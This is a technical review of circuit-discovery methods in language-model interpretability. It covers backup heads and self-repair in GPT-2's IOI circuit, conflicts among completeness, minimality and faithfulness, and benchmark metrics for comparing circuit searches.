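*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how GPT-2 small's negative name movers contribute to self-repair. Given the words "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI, it lowers the logit of the correct name because the name movers are already promoting that name, which appeared earlier in the sentence. When the name movers are removed, the head has less to suppress and the score recovers. The paper added up the changes in downstream components' contributions and found that 10.7 and the other negative head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

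When the name movers promote a name, the negative heads attend to that name more, but the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes the right name, most backup heads hardly responded. The rest of that output must therefore do more to hold them back than the right name's high logit does.

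McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text, but they measured self-repair only on IOI, and the Hydra study used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, knocked out single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

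If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but knocking it out lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in many later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. The paper concludes that a single mechanism is unlikely to explain all of this.

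Some of the repair came from individual neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the text, so there is no fixed list of them to include in a circuit. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

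### Repair without any backup

Another part of the repair comes from normalisation and needs no compensating component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size, usually in a LayerNorm step. Knocking out a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, and one head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5 from the other contributions. If the smaller divisor scales these up by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. More than a third of the head's contribution seems to have come back, although no other component changed its output.

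Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% to normalisation, but they describe this in one place as 30% of the self-repair and in another as 30% of the head's direct effect. These can differ a lot. If a head's direct effect is 1 and self-repair recovers 0.6, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, which is half of the self-repair. They treat the figure only as a rough indication.

This effect also depends on the knockout value. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Knocking out the head made the divisor smaller on 91% of these tokens with resampled values, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. A tester who uses zeros is therefore more likely to see apparent repair that doesn't come from a backup component.

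Four situations can leave the score nearly unchanged after a knockout, and the output of the remaining components shows which one has occurred:

| Situation | What happens to the remaining components | Does a circuit omit anything by leaving them out? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel duplicate | Its output was already there and stays the same | Yes, a component active in the intact model |
| Backup | Its helpful output rises | Yes, a component that matters mainly after damage |
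| Suppressor | Its harmful output shrinks | Yes, a component that lowers the intact score |
| Normalisation | Their outputs stay the same, but the final division scales them up | No |

Duplicates hide a loss only if the score has a ceiling. In the two-path OR model, one working path gives the maximum score of 1. But logits add up, so if three heads each contributed 1 and nothing else responded, removing one would lower the logit difference by 1. The right name might still have the higher logit, in which case accuracy would not change. A tester who measures only accuracy can therefore mistake duplication for repair. To rule out normalisation as the cause of an apparent repair, the tester can repeat the knockout with the normalisation divisor held at its value from the intact run.

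### Evidence since 2025

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined the IOI heads and confirmed that the backup heads compensate for much of the loss when the name movers are removed. Knocking out the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team also fixed the backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This drop was smaller than the 1.11 rise in the backup heads' contribution, so other components probably made up part of the loss.

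They also developed a way to find backups. It measures the effect of knocking out each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after the name movers are removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This takes 284 evaluations for the 141 heads other than the name movers. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that methods that look only at the intact model can fail completely, because a backup that has no effect in the intact model can look identical to an irrelevant component until another component is knocked out.

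The ranking depended on removing the right heads. When other sets of three heads were removed, at a similar depth and with similar damage, the ranking's score fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing. Normalisation did not explain the result. With the normalisation divisors held fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effect, and the ranking's score rose to 98%.

Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests, which gave weaker evidence. Some removed name movers or S-inhibition heads on IOI, and others removed induction or duplicate-token heads on repeated text. In 11 of the 12, heads with more growth tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

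Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, challenge the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting the signal from these neurons, the team turned it down in steps and measured what the later parts of the model contributed. For most of those parts, the contribution followed a straight line:

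E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. The constant "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the slope. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the component contributes 0 in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is at half strength and 1 when the signal is gone. Testing only the first and last cases would suggest that a silent backup had switched on, but a real switch would have stayed at 0 until the signal fell below some level.

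Of the 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each part's range. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

If this is right, the name movers inhibit the backup heads all the time, and knocking out the name movers removes that inhibition. That fits what McDougall and colleagues found about attention. It also places backups and suppressors on a single continuum, since both have negative slopes and differ in what they contribute when the signal is intact. But the main experiments covered one task, and the team had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth. The tests within the normal range also can't rule out other smooth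 curves.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are hard to compare because deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, while replacing a signal with its opposite may not.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports a gradual response. The experiment removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one at a time, from Pythia-410M. The backup response grew with each removal while copy suppression fell towards zero. However, cutting only the direct connections from these heads to selected later heads did not produce the backup response, so the backups in that model must also depend on signals that reach them by other routes.

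In many models, compensation may be a side effect of normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer opposed that contribution less and sometimes supplied part of it. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backups in its IOI circuit.

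### Several minimal circuits

Interchangeable components leave no single smallest circuit. Niels and Iván illustrate backups with a model in which A does half the task and B₁ does the other half. B₁ also holds back B₂, which takes over if B₁ is knocked out. Suppose a circuit passes if it scores as well as the model:

| Circuit | Score | Subset-minimal? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B₁ | 1 | Yes | No |
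| A, B₂ | 1 | Yes | No |
| A, B₁, B₂ | 1 | No | Yes |

The first two circuits are equally small and equally faithful. Neither is complete, because knocking out its B component lowers the circuit's score to 0.5 but leaves the model's score at 1. Their union is complete but not subset-minimal, because either B component can be removed. The union is still minimal under the 2022 definition, which lets the tester knock out B₂ before checking whether B₁ matters.

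GPT-2 small almost certainly has this problem on IOI. If the tolerance is the 26-head circuit's own faithfulness gap of 0.46, the model without its three name movers passes, because it scores about 3.4, only 0.2 below the intact model. It must therefore contain a subset-minimal circuit with no name movers, since one can keep discarding components or groups of components until no smaller part passes. The naive circuit of 13 heads has no backups and also passes, so it must contain a subset-minimal circuit without backups. These two minimal circuits could be the same only if a circuit with neither name movers nor backups passed, which seems very unlikely because the task consists of copying a name.

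The number of alternative circuits grows quickly with the number of steps in the task. If a task has five steps and any one of three interchangeable components can do each step, there are 3⁵ = 243 subset-minimal circuits of five components. Their union has 15 components, and no component belongs to all 243.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute simple Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs. The networks were small enough to check every candidate. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and more than one algorithm fitted the same network. Because the researchers checked every candidate, this ambiguity came from the networks and the criteria, not from an unreliable search.

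A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, examined when this happens, again using small networks and Boolean tasks. Widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections were only weakly linked to uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the circuits became more redundant.

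That last result depends on which circuits are counted. Suppose a network has one working pathway and five idle units. Any combination of the idle units can be added to the pathway, which gives 2⁵ = 32 passing circuits, but only the pathway alone is subset-minimal. Counting all passing circuits can therefore exaggerate how many different mechanisms a network has. Neither study shows how common the problem is in language models, but a wider network has room for more idle units and more interchangeable ones.

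### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers have long known that redundancy can make a simple test of causation fail. Under this test, one event caused another if and only if the second would not have happened without the first. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and either stone alone would break it. If the stones hit together, the two throws overdetermine the outcome. If Suzy's stone hits first, her throw preempts Billy's. In both cases, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

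Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers rely on this kind of test without questioning it, and so miss some causes when several are each sufficient on their own. Parallel duplicates are like the two stones that hit together, while backups are like Billy's late stone. Knocking out the name movers lowers GPT-2 small's score by only 5%, which makes them look almost irrelevant even though they write most of the answer in the intact model.

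Mueller also warns that causal dependence in a network is generally not transitive, meaning that A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Backups can produce this pattern. The name mover suppresses the backup, and the backup affects the output whenever its activity changes. But if the backup compensates perfectly, removing the name mover doesn't change the output. A circuit diagram built by testing one connection at a time could therefore show a route from the name mover through the backup to the output, even though knocking out the name mover doesn't affect the output.

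McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates after a knockout. They suggest using the theory of actual causality, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern set out in a 2016 book. Its main idea is that one may hold other parts of the system at their actual values when testing for a cause. If Billy's stone is held to its actual path, which missed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

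Gong and colleagues' experiment does the same thing to a model. Knocking out the name movers causes a drop of 0.28 logits when the backups can respond and about 0.85 when the backups are held at their original outputs. The larger drop is a better measure of what the name movers did in the intact run, although other components could still respond. The smaller drop better predicts the effect of disabling them.

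When two paths are parallel duplicates, so that either alone can produce the answer, the tester has to knock out both and report them as a joint cause. Knocking out one while holding the other at its actual value doesn't reveal its contribution, because the held path still produces the answer.

### Do backups belong in the circuit?

The 2022 definition of completeness requires a circuit to include its backup components, because a circuit without them fails the test when the tester knocks out the component they replace. Niels and Iván call this requirement a design decision that one could argue either way.

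The argument for including backups is that people use circuits to predict and control models. Disabling the name movers will not stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences, and a circuit without backups would not predict this. Gong and colleagues measured the loss, in logits, that knocking out the name movers causes in a circuit and in the full model. When the circuit had no backups, the two losses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads from their ranking reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. For the documented IOI circuit, which includes the original eight backups, the difference was 0.30. However, a small difference shows only that the circuit predicts the effect of this particular knockout.

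Backup components arguably don't belong in a circuit, because a circuit should explain what the model does, and an undamaged model doesn't need its backups to step in. Rushing and Nanda warn that a knockout can put a model into a state that no input would produce. The model didn't encounter such states in training, so what looks like a safety mechanism may be an accident. Including backups also leaves no obvious place to stop, since backups can have backups of their own, and each new knockout may bring in different components.

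Rushing and Nanda add that researchers looking for a circuit need to know only which components are important, not exactly how much each contributes. Repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones should still stand out. This argument is weaker for borderline components, or on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

The IOI backup heads seem to contribute even when the model runs normally. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the eight heads contributed 0.57 before any knockout, when the whole model scored 2.57. Rushing and Nanda also saw the backup heads copy names in ordinary text. When they gave these heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups started copying names too, which suggests that both groups respond to the same cue.

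Further training can turn a backup into a regular name mover. Chhabra and colleagues found that after three training passes through a set of IOI sentences, head 10.10's direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8 and its attention resembled a name mover's. The head could evidently copy names before any knockout made this visible.

These findings support including 10.10 and the other heads that behave like it. They give much less support for including a component whose only known effect appears after a large knockout with zeros. Before adding such a component, a tester could look for prompts on which it does the job in the undamaged model. If there are some, the component belongs in an account of normal behaviour; otherwise, it belongs only in an account of how the model responds to damage.

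### Reporting alternatives and their shared core

A paper can describe the alternatives together instead of choosing one circuit. For the model with A, B₁ and B₂, it could report "A, with either B₁ or B₂", and add that B₂ acts only when B₁ is missing. This description is as short as either minimal circuit and contains all the information in the complete one.

The shared core is the set of components that belong to every passing circuit. If the pass condition is monotonic, finding the core takes only one knockout per component, because a component is in the core exactly when the model fails without it, which makes that component a blocking set by itself. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP layers in total, so this takes 156 evaluations. When some components lower the score, as the negative name movers do, the condition may not be monotonic, and the knockouts identify only candidates for the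 core.

Reporting only the core isn't enough. In the example, the core is A, which scores only 0.5 alone, and in the task with five steps and three options for each, the core is empty. To find the alternatives, a tester can knock out one interchangeable part and rerun the search on the damaged model, as Wang and colleagues did, or run a greedy search with the components in different orders. The tester should report each alternative with its faithfulness and the knockout that brings it into use.

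For IOI, such a report would list the three name movers as the main heads that write the answer and the backup heads as partial substitutes for them. It would give the backups' contribution before and after knocking out the name movers, and list heads 9.7 and 11.2 separately from the four backups that copy the right name.

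## How completeness, minimality and faithfulness conflict

An invented model with four components, loosely based on the name movers of the IOI circuit, shows how a circuit can do well on one criterion and badly on another:

- A supplies an input that the others need. Without it, the score is 0.
- B₁ writes 3.
- B₂ is a backup. It writes 0.5 normally and 2.5 if B₁ is missing.
- N is a suppressor. It writes −1.

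The whole model scores 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. The table covers every circuit that contains A, since the others all score 0.

| Circuit | Size | Score | Faithfulness gap | Worst incompleteness score | K that gives the worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Nothing |
| A, N | 2 | −1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Nothing, or N |
| A, B₁ | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | B₁ |
| A, B₂ | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | B₂ |
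| A, B₁, N | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | B₁, with or without N |
| A, B₂, N | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | B₂, with or without N |
| A, B₁, B₂ | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | Any K without A |
| All four | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

The circuit {A, B₂} matches the model exactly, but only because the effects of leaving out B₁ and N cancel. Leaving out B₁ lowers the score by 3, but the backup restores 2 of that and leaving out N restores the other 1. Someone who trusted this circuit would expect removing B₂ from the model to stop the behaviour, but the model would still score 2.

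Adding the backup to {A, B₁} lowers the worst incompleteness score from 1.5 to 1 but raises the faithfulness gap from 0.5 to 1. Adding the suppressor instead leaves the gap at 0.5 but raises the worst incompleteness score to 2.5, because a circuit that loses B₁ then has only N left. The model uses both components, but adding either one alone makes the circuit worse on one of the two measures. Adding both brings both measures to zero. Real models have this problem too, as shown by the naive IOI circuit, which is more faithful than the full one despite having no backups.

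Only the whole model is complete, and it also passes the 2022 minimality test. Removing A lowers the score by 2.5, and removing N raises it by 1. Removing B₁ after B₂ lowers the score by 3, and removing B₂ after B₁ lowers it by 2.5. So the three 2022 criteria don't contradict each other here. The conflict arises because researchers also want a circuit smaller than the model, which the 2022 version of minimality doesn't guarantee.

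{A} passes the removal test because the model scores 0 without A, even though A alone can't do any of the task. The smallest acceptable circuit therefore has one component under the removal test, two if the faithfulness gap must be zero, and four if the circuit must be complete.

### AND, OR and ADDER junctions

Chen and colleagues give a more general account of the conflict, using the removal test as their measure of completeness. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs only one edge into each OR junction, but every edge into each AND and ADDER junction (an ADDER sums its inputs). The smallest circuit that passes the removal test instead needs every edge into each OR and ADDER junction, but only one into each AND, since cutting one edge is enough to disable an AND.

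Suppose a model outputs (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄), where each junction is worth 1 when active:

| Inputs in the circuit | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The first circuit is perfectly faithful but fails the removal test, because A₄ keeps the OR active. The second passes the removal test but does only half the task. Both have three inputs, and only the full set of four is faithful and passes the removal test.

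The derivation assumes that each junction feeds the output directly. In deeper networks, the removal test can require much less of a circuit than the derivation suggests. If the edges from the two junctions to the output also count as removable, cutting those two disables the whole model, so a circuit containing only those edges passes the test without any of the four inputs. The scheme also assumes that every input to an ADDER pushes the output in the same direction. It therefore doesn't account for suppressors like N, which is why {A, B₂} could reach a gap of zero while leaving N out.

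### Searching from both directions

Most search methods start from a clean run of the model, corrupt one edge at a time, and keep the edges whose corruption changes the output. Researchers call this *noising*. *Denoising* starts from a corrupted run and restores one edge at a time. For a junction with two inputs, the two procedures reveal different things:

| Junction | Clean run, one input corrupted | Corrupted run, one input restored |
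|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising one input at a time misses the inputs to an OR gate because the other input keeps the gate active. Denoising one input at a time misses the inputs to an AND gate because restoring one isn't enough to activate it. Both methods detect the inputs to an ADDER gate.

How much a search misses depends on whether it removes edges permanently as it goes. A greedy method such as ACDC finds that removing the first input to an OR gate makes no difference, so it discards that input. Removing the second input would then change the output, so the search keeps it. The search order alone determines which input is kept. EAP, a faster method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients, discards nothing while scoring, so it gives both inputs a low score and can miss the whole gate.

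Chen and colleagues checked this on a tiny transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. They built the OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With both heads running, x is 2 and the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and EAP found neither head. ACDC found one. Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep, also found one, and which one it found depended on the starting values.

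Their remedy is to search by both noising and denoising. For ACDC and EAP, they add each edge's noising and denoising effects, and for Edge Pruning, they average the results of two separate searches. Comparing the noising and denoising circuits also sorts the edges. Those found only by noising feed an AND, those found only by denoising feed an OR, and those found by both feed an ADDER. This sorting works only if the circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these will look like AND edges.

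They tested the combined method on IOI, greater-than and grammatical agreement in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing an ordinary noising circuit with the same number of edges, and the difference was largest for EAP. On IOI, the sorting of edges into OR and AND junctions fit the roles of the heads. OR junctions almost always took their inputs from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND junctions combined inputs from heads with different roles. For example, induction heads needed input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads.

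The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined method reduced the average disagreement by about 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. These reductions are small, since two circuits of that size can disagree on up to 2,000 edges. Without the original levels of disagreement, it is hard to tell what share of the variation they removed. Averaging two searches would also make the results more consistent even if neither found new OR edges, so the removal results are better evidence that the method recovers these edges.

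In the main text, Chen and colleagues describe the combined and noising circuits as about equally faithful and the denoising circuits as less so, although an appendix reports that the combined version was much better for EAP. They concede that this makes it hard to show their circuits are superior, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. But they also say that a second edge into an OR gate adds nothing to faithfulness, so a method that finds such edges shouldn't be expected to improve it. Since the combined and noising circuits had the same number of edges, the new edges also had to displace others, so it is arguably a good result that the combined circuits were no less faithful.

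### Scores at every size

When researchers compare one circuit from each of two models, the faithfulness target they choose can determine which model appears to have the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. At a faithfulness target of 70%, the standard model needed fewer edges. At 80% to 85%, the two tied. At 90%, the standard model needed 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needed 1,000. At 95%, they needed 16,000 and 2,000 respectively.

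Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, avoid choosing a size by scoring a search method over a whole series of circuits. The method ranks the model's edges, and they build ten circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of them. For each circuit they compute

f = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

which is 0 for a circuit that recovers nothing and 1 for one that matches the model. They plot f against k, the proportion of edges kept, and measure two areas:

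- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

Mueller and colleagues introduced two measures, CPR and CMD, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. CPR suits researchers looking for components that help the model do a task, because circuits that outperform the model score better. CMD suits those trying to explain everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt its performance. On both measures, methods do better if they reach good faithfulness with few edges, so each measure combines faithfulness with a preference for small circuits. Mueller and colleagues say that this is mainly useful for comparing methods and doesn't measure minimality in absolute terms.

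The two areas can rank the same components differently. In the invented model, compare two rankings that both begin with A and end with N:

| Ranking | f with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 components | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B₁, B₂, N | 0, 0, 1.2, 1.4, 1 | 0.775 | 0.525 |
| A, B₂, B₁, N | 0, 0, 1, 1.4, 1 | 0.725 | 0.475 |

The first ranking scores better on CPR, and the second scores better on CMD. CMD is supposed to be the measure for explaining the full algorithm, but the second ranking puts the backup ahead of the component it backs up.

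Measuring each edge's effect exactly gave the benchmark's best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.49, while the best method scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the exact method is slow. They also point out that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. One would expect this mismatch in a model with OR junctions.

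The areas also depend on the scale of the size axis. On the benchmark's linear scale, circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges take up half the axis, and those with less than 1% take up a hundredth. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can affect a comparison between two faithfulness curves for grammatical agreement in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. One curve rose from the smallest circuits. The other stayed at zero until about 1% of the components were included, then rose above the full model's performance. The second curve had the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06).

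Their alternative score averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale and counts any value above 1 as 1. The early curve scores higher on this measure, 0.76 to 0.59. However, the cap hides missing suppressors. In the invented model, {A, B₁}, {A, B₂} and {A, B₁, B₂} would all score 1. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are common enough for this to matter. Rai, Geva and Yao found that trimming their transfer results to that range would have misrepresented about an eighth of them.

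Neither CPR nor CMD measures what happens when the circuit is removed. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measure both how well a circuit works alone and how well the model works without it. They use a small model trained on children's stories to keep only a few neurons in each layer active at once. After a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do, the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons recovered 95% of that probability, but zeroing the same neurons in the full model still left about 20% of it. Stopping the search at the faithfulness target therefore left too few neurons in the circuit to pass the removal test. The animacy circuits described earlier showed the reverse, since far fewer edges were needed to break the task than to perform it.

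Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a removal curve, *kill*, which is 1 minus the completeness ratio that Marks and colleagues use. It equals 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate component. A second curve, *net*, subtracts the average damage the removal does to the model's other tasks. They compared methods on five tasks in each of three models. Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking by knocking out everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while their own method, JuntaLearner, learns by knocking out the circuit itself. Each method did best on the kind of knockout used to train it. With one fixed configuration per model, JuntaLearner was ahead on *kill* in 12 of the 15 cases and on *net* in 13, but Matryoshka Attribution was ahead on faithfulness in eight.

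A wrong circuit can look perfect even with both curves. In the invented model, {A, B₂} has a faithfulness of 1. Its kill score is also 1 because removing A stops everything, and its net score is 1 if A serves no other task. Only a partial knockout shows the problem, because with B₂ removed, the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 2.

The faithfulness curve doesn't reliably identify the best circuit of a given size either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared pairs of equally large circuits. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better KL-divergence score agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. This happened even though both measurements used resampled knockouts.

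### A circuit of 189 heads

The in-context learning circuit that Gao and Gao published in November 2026 is an example of this conflict in a current model. Their main test case is Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. Once the model has stored each example's class with its label, about ninety "reader" heads look up the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and about two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label.

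To test faithfulness, they kept only the named heads at the last position of the prompt and left every earlier position intact. The test therefore covers how the model reads the stored examples but not how it stores them. They scored the model by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. With resampled knockouts, their results imply these margins:

| Heads kept at the last position | Labels such as "foo" and "bar" | Labels such as "zorp" and "quil" |
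|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin, though the share ranges from 49% to 77% depending on the labels and on whether they used resampled values or averages. They found the other 110 heads by testing prompts whose labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". Many more heads can copy a meaningful word than an invented one. Adding the 110 heads to the circuit raised its margin to more than twice the model's on both kinds of invented label.

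The faithfulness gap therefore roughly tripled, from 0.28 to 0.89 on the first kind of label and from 0.47 to 1.26 on the second. The larger circuit resembles {A, B₁, B₂} in the invented model because it contains the components that help and lacks some that hurt. On balance, the heads it omits lower the full model's margin. When Gao and Gao removed those in layers 20 to 27, the margin rose by 0.40 and 0.99, and when they removed those in layers 28 to 35, it rose by 0.35 and 0.65.

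They nevertheless call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing what is left there doesn't lower the margin. This tests only whether the circuit lacks anything helpful. The circuit already fails the 2022 definition of completeness when K is empty. It did better on a removal test in a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Removing the same 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 and 1.00, and removing every head lowered it by 0.60 and 1.00. The overshoot also doesn't occur in every case. In Llama-3.2-3B, a circuit of 163 heads came within 0.03 of the intact margin on the first kind of label, though it exceeded the margin by 0.75 on the second.

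Gao and Gao give up on a minimal set of heads. No reader or brake is necessary by itself. The largest loss from removing any single head was 0.14, for a head that works out the class of the new sentence. They justify giving up on minimality with a limit on how much one head can contribute directly to the margin, which is set by how much the head attends to the stored labels and how strongly its weights turn them into output. No head they measured contributed more than 0.2 directly, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads (1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5).

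The arithmetic is sound, but it justifies only seven heads, not 189. Gao and Gao's experiments also suggest that limited output is only part of the reason for the large number. If it were the whole reason, amplifying a few readers should make up for losing the others. When they knocked out 17 of 20 readers, the margin fell by 0.89 on one kind of label. Multiplying the output of the other three by four still left the margin 0.46 below normal, and multiplying it by eight made the margin worse. The missing heads seem to carry information that the three lack. Gao and Gao say it is still an open question why training spread the work so widely.

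The bound also doesn't show that the circuit would fail the 2022 minimality test, which they didn't run. Heads that share a function could well pass it, as redundant paths do.

They propose judging sparsity separately for each step. Where a step needs little output, the model may concentrate it in a few heads. They could name 16 heads that detect a repeated label, and two that carry 40% of the effect of switching the new sentence to the other class. Where many heads add up, they describe the group by the direction it reads or writes in the model's activity and compare that direction with random ones. This is a reasonable way to relax minimality, because it replaces the claim that each head is needed with a different claim that others can test.

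### Choosing which criterion to relax

A tester who wants a short explanation of how the model normally gets its answer should relax the completeness criterion. A circuit such as {A, B₁} has a gap of 0.5 but is easier to understand than the whole model. The tester shouldn't choose among small circuits by the smallest gap alone, since that would select {A, B₂}, and should also check what each component does in the intact run. Simply removing components can give misleading results here too. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that knocking out the backup name movers as a group had a larger effect (0.74) than knocking out the name movers (0.14). When they held other downstream components at their intact values, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

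Someone who plans to edit or damage the model needs a complete circuit more than a small one, but it only has to be complete for the knockouts they might make. Wu and colleagues call completeness computationally intractable, and testing it over every set K usually is. But if only five components might be edited or damaged, there are 32 sets to test. For this purpose, a backup component belongs in the circuit if one of those 32 knockouts brings it into use.

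A circuit used to disable a behaviour doesn't need to be faithful. Removing the set {A} is enough to disable the behaviour, even though {A} does nothing alone. The net score is then a better guide than the faithfulness gap. An engineer who wants the model to do the task *better* can also accept a circuit that scores higher than the model, and CPR is the appropriate measure. But an explanation of why the model is less confident than it could be, or why it sometimes gets the answer wrong, has to include the suppressors, so a score above the model's counts against a circuit as much as a score below it.

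Chen and colleagues imagine one task that uses a certain edge and another that works only without it. In a minimal faithful circuit for the first task, the edge would look indispensable. A circuit that also includes alternatives to that edge would show whether it is one of several inputs to an OR, in which case an engineer could remove it and keep both tasks working. They propose this as future work and haven't yet tried it on a model.
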